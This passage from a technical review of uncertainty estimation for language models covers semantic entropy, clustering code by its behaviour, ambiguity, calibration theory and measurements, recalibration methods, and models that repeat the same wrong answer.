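Arana and colleagues also found no benefit from semantic entropy over entropy of the final answers. The two scores had equal AUROCs for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while final-answer entropy had a slightly higher AUROC for GPT-4o-mini (0.793 against 0.766) and GPT-4o (0.643 against 0.609). But semantic entropy also grouped answers by number, letter or whether they obeyed the rule, so the two were practically the same measure, as Arana and colleagues acknowledge. The result supports skipping an entailment classifier when software can extract a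 short final answer, but it doesn't show whether grouping by meaning helps with free text.

Across all tasks, all five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the agreed answer was wrong in 40 of them. In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong 61 times. Any disagreement was therefore a strong warning, but 40% of the errors came with complete agreement. Scoring each combination only by whether all five samples agreed gives an overall AUROC of about 0.76.

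The researchers also tried to repair uncertain answers by asking the model to reason step by step. Repairing only the 99 unstable cases raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, and repairing all cases raised it to 100%. Accuracy would be exactly 92.3% if every repair succeeded and only the 40 stable errors remained. Such perfect results are hard to believe because GPT-4o-mini had answered only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so these gains probably overstate what repair would achieve elsewhere.

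### Programs that behave the same way

Two programs can do the same thing even if their code looks very different, and changing a single character can change a program's results. Software can compare two programs by running both on the same inputs. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) has the model write several programs and a varied set of test inputs, without the expected outputs. Programs that behave the same way on these inputs are grouped together, and the confidence score is the share of programs in the largest group.

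Suppose the task is to count the test scores that are at least 50. One program counts scores where s ≥ 50, another where s > 49, and a third where s > 50. The first two belong in the same group if all scores are whole numbers. The third is wrong, but its output differs only if an input contains a score of exactly 50. Without such an input, all three programs form one group and the entropy is zero. Instead of running the programs on a few inputs, *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which is slower but covers many inputs at once by analysing a program with symbols in place of particular values.

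Methods of this kind assume that correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. *UCoder* (2025) describes this as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". The assumption is reasonable when the task allows only one output for each input, but not when it allows several, as in "return any shortest path".

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also measure how much the programs' behaviour differs. Their main score is

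D = Σ pᵢ dᵢ, summed over every group except that of the program shown to the user

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i and dᵢ is their average difference from the shown program over the test inputs. A different output counts as 1, and so does a crash in only one of the programs. If both crash, the difference is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type.

If seven of ten programs behave like the one shown and the other three form a second group, the entropy is 0.61. D is 0.03 if the two groups give different outputs on one of ten inputs, and 0.30 if they differ on all ten. It isn't obvious that this distinction should improve error detection, since a program that fails on one input is still wrong. The table shows AUROC on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with ten programs and ten inputs per problem.

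| Model | Problems solved | D | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.687 |

He and colleagues attribute the gain to measuring distance. But semantic entropy in this comparison used a language model to judge whether programs were equivalent, while D used the programs' behaviour when run. The two scores differ in how they group programs and in how they weigh disagreement, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered more. Running the programs was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per problem compared with 13 for semantic entropy.

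The test inputs were variations on those supplied with the problems, which a user may not have. The AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787 when the inputs were generated from the problem description alone. Using up to 1,000 inputs per problem brought no clear improvement. *Code-MUE* (2026) also runs programs on generated inputs, and needs neither the model's internals nor tests with known answers.

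Grouping programs by exact output failed on BigCodeBench, whose larger tasks often allow several valid outputs. He et al. instead grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfied, much as Arana et al. grouped answers by whether they obeyed a rule. D then reached an AUROC of only 0.668, which suggests that the conditions covered just part of what made a program correct.

### When the question causes the spread

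Factual questions can also have several correct answers, either because the question asks for any one of them or because it is unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates these cases with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking what it means.

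The study tested five post-trained models, including GPT-4.1. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). The last column combines the single-answer and unclear questions.

| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer and unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
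| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every score did worse when something other than missing knowledge affected the spread of sampled answers. Several valid answers raise the entropy even when a model knows the subject well. If it names each Civil War faction half the time, the entropy is 0.69, the same as for a model that wavers between a right and a wrong answer. Unclear questions caused the opposite problem. The models usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The scores showed the same decline in a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

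The result for unclear questions depends partly on how the study marked answers. It counted any answer as wrong unless the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. Semantic entropy was not designed to detect a missing request for clarification. But the failure still matters in practice, because a user with an unclear question would see the same confident answer.

Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested 1,740 prompts, some of which needed clarification. Semantic entropy was significantly higher on those prompts for only two of five models, whereas EigenScore with a separate embedding model was higher for all five. Even the largest EigenScore difference would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.59 if the two kinds of prompt were equally common and the scores were normally distributed.

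One remedy is to estimate separately whether the question is ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one model to estimate ambiguity and another to predict errors from that estimate and uncertainty scores. They give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after 21. Their system put the chance of error at 73.8% using semantic entropy alone, and at 0.0% when it also used the ambiguity estimate. The answer was acceptable.

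For Qwen3-14B, the ambiguity estimate raised semantic entropy's rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a set of questions with human labels for ambiguity, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Giving the system the actual ambiguity labels helped less, with ratios of 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the estimate may also reflect how hard a question is, in which case ambiguity explains only part of the gain. The reported figures are probably somewhat high, since the researchers chose their training settings using the same questions.

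Nahum and colleagues measure a question's ambiguity without generating answers. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, the software groups versions with the same interpretation, and the entropy of these groups measures the ambiguity. If each interpretation has one definite answer, and no two interpretations share an answer, the answers would give the same entropy, so generating them is unnecessary. Otherwise, the answers can mislead. If a model has learned only when the American version of *The Office* ended, it may give that date for the British one too, which hides the ambiguity. If a model gives different answers to two rewordings of the same interpretation, a clear question looks ambiguous.

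Their method detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.63, only slightly better than the 0.61 of the best method that used answers, but it needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

### Checking the rule directly

Measuring agreement is unnecessary when software can check an answer quickly and the check covers everything that makes the answer right. For the Game of 24, the software calculates the result and confirms that the expression uses each number once. For an ordinary Sudoku, it checks the rows, columns, boxes and printed digits. Minesweeper takes more work because the software has to consider every arrangement of mines that fits the clues, but small boards are still easy to check. The boards in the multiple-solution study's main experiment had at most 14 hidden cells, so the software had at most 16,384 arrangements to try.

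As with proofs, one answer that passes a complete check is enough. If each sampled answer has a 20% chance of being correct, ten independent samples include at least one correct answer 89% of the time. A majority vote could easily fail here, because one wrong answer with a 30% probability would usually win.

Many checks are only partial. One of Arana and colleagues' instructions is to give three colours as a list in JSON, a standard data format. Software can confirm that the list is valid and has three items, but needs further information to check that the items are colours. Tests of a program likewise cover only some inputs. In such cases, a system can discard the answers that fail the check and use agreement to compare the rest.

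Claims that a puzzle has no solution are harder to check than solutions. If a model's answer is that 1, 1, 1 and 1 can't make 24, there is no expression to evaluate, so software has to search every possible calculation. This is quick for four numbers but can become impossible for larger puzzles. Agreement among sampled answers may then be the only evidence available, and the model could have missed the same solution every time.

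## Whether the share of agreeing answers is the probability of being right

Experiments suggest that when a base model answers directly and seven of ten sampled answers mean the same thing, that shared answer is roughly 70% likely to be right. For the post-trained models that most people use, the probability is often much lower.

### Measuring calibration over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues did not measure calibration in 2023 because nobody can list every string that states the correct answer. Researchers can measure the calibration of the top-group share, the fraction of sampled answers in the largest group with the same meaning, without such a list. They record this share for each question and whether the largest group is right, then compare shares with accuracy over many questions.

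The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts the questions into bins by share and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average share in bin b|

where n_b is the number of questions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 60 questions have shares averaging 0.9, and 75% of their top answers are right, while 40 questions have shares averaging 0.5, and 55% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

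The share depends on the rule for deciding which answers are equivalent, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that grouping by meaning can introduce errors. In the earlier BSkyB example, the top group's share was 0.4 with two-way entailment and 0.9 with grouping by year. The top answer is acceptable under both rules, so the stricter rule makes the model look much less confident than it should be.

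Some papers use "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to state its confidence. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80, which they describe as better calibration. But the model's average confidence was still about 89%, although only 63% of its answers were right. It stated about 95% confidence on average when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

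### Why a base model might be calibrated

Nobody trains a base model so that the share of its sampled answers in the largest same-meaning group matches its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this match, which they call semantic calibration, is a by-product of learning to predict text.

Their argument starts by treating the model as a classifier. For a question *x*, the equivalence rule assigns every possible answer *z* to a group, and each group's probability is the total for its answers, as in semantic entropy. The classifier predicts the most probable group, *k\**. Its confidence *c* is that group's probability, which the top-group share estimates. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with confidence *c*, a fraction *c* of the predictions are right:

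P(k\* is right | confidence = c) = c, for every *c*

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. To lower the confidence to 0.6, we can multiply the probability of every answer in the top group by 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. This also lowers the training loss, which is the average of −ln p(y | x) over the reference answers *y*. The part of the loss that depends on the confidence falls from −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The rest stays the same because the change preserves the relative probabilities of answers within the top group and of answers outside it.

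Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this works in general. They consider every reweighting of the form

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) · e^τ(c) if *z* is in the top group, and p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

where τ is any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. Their theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such reweighting lowers its loss:

E[−ln p(y | x)] ≤ E[−ln p′(y | x)], for every τ

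The proof uses the rate at which a very weak reweighting changes the loss. This rate is E[τ(c) · (c − a)], where *a* is 1 if the reference answer is in the top group and 0 otherwise. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, the rate is zero for every τ, and because the loss is convex, stronger reweightings can't lower the loss either. If confidence and accuracy differ at some level, a τ with the right sign at that level lowers the loss.

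The theorem applies to any model, good or bad, so it doesn't show that real models are calibrated. Showing that takes two further steps, one of which is to assume that training a base model removes every improvement the model could easily learn. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a weaker result by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved that the best network of a given size leaves no improvement that a somewhat smaller network could represent, but real training may not find the best network.

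The other step concerns which reweightings are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. In the example above, the right adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by

1 − g + 0.64g

where *g* is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the top group. The factor is 0.64 for a token that guarantees the top answer and 1 for a token that rules it out. To make this adjustment, the model has to predict *g* as it writes, and it also needs its overall confidence at the start to set the factor of 0.64. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

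| Step in the argument | Support |
| --- | --- |
| If a model can foresee its own distribution of answers, the reweighting is easy to learn | Conjecture; proved only that a small circuit can compute it from those predictions |
| If a reweighting is easy to learn, training leaves nothing to gain from it | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result |
| If no reweighting lowers the loss, the model is calibrated, and the reverse | Proved |

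The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict its distribution of answers before it starts writing. The questions also have to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception, since it consists of questions that people often get wrong. The theory makes no such prediction for models trained on rewards or preferences, because their training doesn't minimise the same loss.

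A model that is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions may not be calibrated on every part of the set. It could be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport, with the errors cancelling out. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model should also be calibrated on each part if it can easily tell which part a question belongs to.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They took questions from GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for models). For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt. The examples showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase,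 a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought, GSM8K | Chain of thought, OpenMathInstruct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | calibrated | underconfident | underconfident |
| Post-trained | often overconfident | underconfident | overconfident |

Nearly all of the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. A small model is wrong more often, but its answers also agree less often, so the share that agree can still match its accuracy.

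The effect of post-training on calibration seems to depend on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version further trained to prefer some answers over others. The imitation-trained version was better calibrated than the preference-trained one. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, but the comparison covers only one line of models. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had already reported parts of the overall pattern, so the results support the theory less strongly than they would if the whole pattern had been new.

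### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident on GSM8K

A model usually can't predict its final answer to a mathematics problem before reasoning through it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when the model uses a chain of thought, but it doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

On GSM8K, the base models were underconfident because of how majority voting works. Suppose a model gets the correct answer, 25, in 60% of its solutions to Henry's cycling problem, and the other 40% scatter over many different numbers. In a sample of 50, the most common answer will almost certainly be 25. If most problems are like this, the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time, but its share is only about 60%.

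The share of 0.6 is a good estimate of the chance that a single sampled solution to Henry's problem is right, so a system that samples one solution and shows it would be right 60% of the time. But the share can be far too low as an estimate of the chance that the majority answer is right. Anyone who reports it as a probability therefore has to specify which answer it describes.

### A test that needs no answer key

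The theory also suggests a way to predict calibration without knowing any correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether base models could learn to foresee their own answers:

1. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question and reduced each one to its final number.
2. They trained a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, to produce those numbers directly from the question. For answers that had used a chain of thought, the adapter had to skip the reasoning.
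3. They measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers on 2,000 questions kept out of the training.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is

gap = average of −ln q(answer | question) − semantic entropy

where *q* is the adapter's probability. If the first term is 1.1 and the semantic entropy is 0.9, the gap is 0.2. Perfect foresight would give a gap of zero, even if all the answers were wrong.

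They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles. Where the gap was small, the original model was well calibrated. The gap and the calibration error were both large for chains of thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences. There were only 15 combinations, all from one model family and one set of problems, so the result may mostly reflect the difference between reasoning and answering directly. A stronger test would compare questions of different difficulty within one style.

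### Overconfidence in commercial models

Commercial models are post-trained, and their shares of agreeing answers are often far higher than their probability of being right. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning. PopQA includes many questions about obscure facts, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the top answer, followed by the ECE of its share.

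| Model | SimpleQA | PopQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34%, 0.18 | 40%, 0.26 | 10%, 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48%, 0.35 | 51%, 0.39 | 21%, 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61%, 0.17 | 51%, 0.31 | 15%, 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23%, 0.35 | 41%, 0.30 | 7%, 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26%, 0.51 | 39%, 0.47 | 5%, 0.67 |

On SimpleQA, the largest group of answers with the same meaning contained about 84% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples on average, but the answer from that group was right only 48% of the time. The gap between agreement and accuracy was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models often repeated the same wrong answer across samples.

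The models' stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the share of agreeing answers in only three of the 15 combinations. The comparison may be unfair to stated confidence, though, because the researchers counted any reply without a readable confidence as 100% confident.

Very little of the overconfidence comes from using the same samples to choose an answer and to measure its share. If two answers are equally likely, one of them will usually come up more often by chance. The more common answer then has an average share of 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50, although each answer's true probability is 0.5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer with 25 samples and measuring its share in another 25, which gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability under the model. The table uses this method. Separating the samples lowered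 the ECE in all 15 combinations, but only by 0.006 to 0.020.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar problem on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Students on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In 77% of the results for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were slightly more accurate.

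In the same study, asking GPT-4.1 mini for a chain of thought improved its calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. The accuracy of its majority answers rose from 52% to 58%, while its average agreement barely changed (0.80 before, 0.79 after). Higher accuracy at the same level of agreement improves the calibration of an overconfident model, but it would make a calibrated model underconfident. This may explain why the results for base models seem to contradict this one.

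Agreement was less misleading in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which compared answers from repeated runs of AI agents. The ECE was 0.09 for a Llama model and between 0.15 and 0.17 for Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models. The error therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, so a correction that works for one may not work for another.

### Converting shares into probabilities

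Drawing more samples can't correct overconfidence. As *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out, voting removes sampling noise but not the model's systematic errors. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to get the most votes. Measuring how often agreement is misleading requires questions with known answers.

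With such a labelled set, the simplest correction is to look up how often answers with the same share were right. Isotonic regression does this on the condition that a higher share never gets a lower probability. In the invented example below, answers with a share of 0.8 were right slightly less often than answers with a share of 0.6, so the method pools the two groups and gives them the same probability.

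| Top-group share | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Probability after isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(us + v))

where *s* is the score, and the labelled examples determine *u* and *v*. It needs less data than isotonic regression but can't follow a curve of a different shape.

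Both methods correct the probabilities without ranking the answers any better, so in the example every unanimous answer gets a probability of 0.80, including the 40 that are wrong. The correction also fails when higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on hard science questions. For the Llama model, only 28.6% of the answers with the highest agreement were right, which was lower than the share for the answers with the lowest agreement. A mapping that has to rise with agreement can do little more than give all of these answers a similar low probability.

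Researchers can also use a labelled set to change the samples themselves. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fitting a single sampling temperature to reference answers improved calibration for three post-trained models from 2024. The fitted temperature also improved the ranking, because changing the temperature changes which answers the model gives. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 at temperature 1, 0.834 at 0.5 and 0.853 at the fitted temperature. This approach won't work with the newest commercial models, whose users can't set the temperature.

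The same idea applies when the groups stand for states of the world, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40, but the total for urgent care stays at 0.60. A mapping fitted on other cases might then convert 0.60 into a probability of 0.51 that the patient's condition is urgent. Dixon reports that such mappings worked on new cases and were largely stable when the prompt was paraphrased, but that the order of the evidence still affected results.

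Researchers can also train the model itself so that agreement tracks correctness, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).

### When the conversion fails on new questions

A mapping from shares to probabilities works on new questions if answers with a given share are right as often as they were in the labelled set. The new questions can produce more low shares, provided that the labelled set included enough of them. But if 80% of unanimous answers were right in the labelled set and only 50% are right on the new questions, the mapping will overstate their probability of being right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, treats a stable mix of scores and stable accuracy at each score as separate assumptions to test. Reweighting the old examples can correct for a change in the mix, but not for a change in accuracy at each score.

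Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured what happens when the questions or the model change. They used the average probability of the tokens in the final answer as their score, rather than the share of agreeing answers, but the method of correction is the same. The table shows the change in ECE relative to no correction, so negative numbers are improvements. GSMHard is a harder version of GSM8K, and the Platt column uses a simplified form of Platt scaling with one parameter.

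| Mapping fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic | Platt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |

The Llama model solved 82% of the GSM8K problems and 35% of the GSMHard ones, and its token probabilities were very high on both. A mapping fitted on GSM8K lowers its confidence to around 0.82, which is still too high for GSMHard but closer than before. A mapping fitted on GSMHard lowers its confidence much further, which makes the model badly underconfident on GSM8K. Applying one model's mapping to another can be even worse. The last row implies that Platt scaling pushed Llama's confidence almost to zero on problems that it mostly solved.

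On the same kind of questions, Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples helped considerably. Hard sets needed fewer examples than easy ones, because a small random sample from an easy set contains few confident errors. Fifty examples still leave a lot of uncertainty about how often answers with a given share of agreement are right. If 25 of the examples have unanimous answers and 80% of those are right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

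Unlabelled questions from the new set can help when labels are scarce. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) tested a correction that combines them with labels from the old set, in cases where the two sets differed in difficulty, task or subject. The correction closed a median of 87% of the gap between a mapping fitted on the old labels and one fitted on labels from the new set, with a range of 17% to 102%. Using 1,000 unlabelled questions instead of 100 made little difference.

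*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits confidence to agreement without using any labels. When the language of the mathematics problems changed, the method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But its mathematical guarantee no longer holds after such a change, so a user would still need some labeled answers to check whether the probabilities were right.

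## When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer

A labelled set of questions can show that 20% of unanimous answers are wrong, but not which ones. Identifying the wrong ones requires information that the meaning groups don't contain.

### Why the groups can't reveal a consistent error

Suppose a model answers "G12C" all ten times when asked what sotorasib targets, and "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. The first answer is right and the second is wrong (the capital is Canberra), but each question produces a single group of ten answers. Any score computed from the groups alone must therefore be the same for both questions. Semantic entropy is 0 and the top-group share is 1 in each case.

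Consistent errors therefore limit AUROC even when the score ranks every other answer perfectly. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and *r* the same share for right answers. A consistent error ties with the unanimous right answers and ranks above the right answers whose samples varied, so semantic entropy can reach at most

AUROC = 1 − w(1 − r/2)

When Arana and colleagues tested four commercial models, all five samples agreed for 40 of the 101 wrong answers and 381 of the 419 right ones. A confidence score based only on agreement among the five samples could therefore reach an AUROC of at most 0.78 in separating right answers from wrong ones.

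Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that consistent errors have different causes from confabulations and "need to be handled separately". Farquhar says in a University of Oxford news release about the paper, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, that the most dangerous failures of AI are the confident and systematic ones. The researchers also call their AUROC figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because their tests count every wrong answer as an error, including consistent ones.

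This is a fair description of the method's purpose, but it doesn't help someone who sees an entropy of zero and must decide whether to trust the answer. That person wants to avoid every kind of error, so the relevant figure is the AUROC over all errors.

The boundary between the two kinds of error also depends on the sample size and the temperature. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, and a single alternative has the rest, 15 samples will all give the wrong answer 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples give it about 40% of the time. An error with the same cause can therefore look like a confabulation in one experiment and a consistent error in another.

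### How often unanimous answers are wrong

*Semantic Energy* reports that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some sets of questions, but only the highest of its four results is close to half. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong 44% of the time on a Chinese set of factual questions and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu, the figures on the same two sets were 23% and 14%.

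Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

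If this pattern continues, semantic entropy will get worse at finding errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 scattered errors and 10 consistent ones, a larger model makes 10 of each, and 80% of both models' right answers are unanimous. The highest possible AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.70, even though the larger model is more accurate. Tan and colleagues' models date from 2024, but the commercial models of 2026 in the previous section also gave consistent answers far more often than correct ones.

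Some confident errors occur even when the model can answer the question. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put some text before each question, such as a request for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the answer became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers had high certainty. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

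The model gave the right answer without the extra text, so neither missing knowledge nor a learned misconception explains such errors. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the necessary knowledge and by how certain it is, aiming to match each kind to a remedy.

### Questions that invite misconceptions

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that people often get wrong, so models should often repeat the same wrong answer on it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare scores based on a model's output with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled answers to read the model's internal state. The table shows AUROC for four models.

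| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The output-based scores are close to chance for most of the models, but the internal state contains clear information about which answer is correct. This information also has some influence on what the model writes. When the researchers shifted Qwen2 7B's internal state in the direction the probe had learned, the error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56% to 52%. Shifting it the opposite way raised the error rate to 61%, and shifting it in random directions hardly changed the rate.

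The comparison probably exaggerates the probes' advantage. The probes judged right and wrong answers that the researchers supplied, rather than answers the model wrote. Semantic entropy is measured per question, so it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. On three other question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2 7B, about the same as a simple classifier based on the model's internal state (0.91 to 0.97).

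Probes also depend heavily on their training questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three other question sets. Training on several sets at once raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. A probe is therefore a practical remedy only for developers who have varied labelled examples and access to the model's internal state.

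Semantic entropy still works on TruthfulQA for some models. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiment, it had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.90 on the OPT models' own answers. These are base models, which tend to give more varied answers than post-trained ones.

### When post-training makes answers more alike

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often ten answers to a TruthfulQA question all fall into one group. On 200 questions, this happened 1.0% of the time for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% of the time for the post-trained version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. The effect was much smaller in other model families, with rates of 5.5% for a post-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

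Liu identifies the main cause as preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The evidence comes from two other models, Zephyr and Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

| Version | Zephyr, one group | Zephyr, average groups | Tulu 3, one group | Tulu 3, average groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
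| After imitating example answers | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Zephyr results only partly support Liu. Preference training raised the number of single-group questions from three to eight, but the average number of groups fell about as much during imitation training as during preference training. In Tulu 3, whose last stage also included rewards for correct answers, the average number of groups rose. No version of Qwen3-14B from between the two stages is public. The experiments therefore show that post-training made Qwen's answers more alike, but not that preference training was responsible.

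How often all ten sampled answers fall in one group also depends on the rule for deciding which answers are equivalent. Liu's main rule merges answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, so the grouping depends on wording as well as meaning. On 790 questions, this rule put all ten of Qwen's answers in one group 40% of the time, while grouping by embeddings did so 79% of the time. On the 200-question subset, two-way entailment did so only 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the letter-pair rule.

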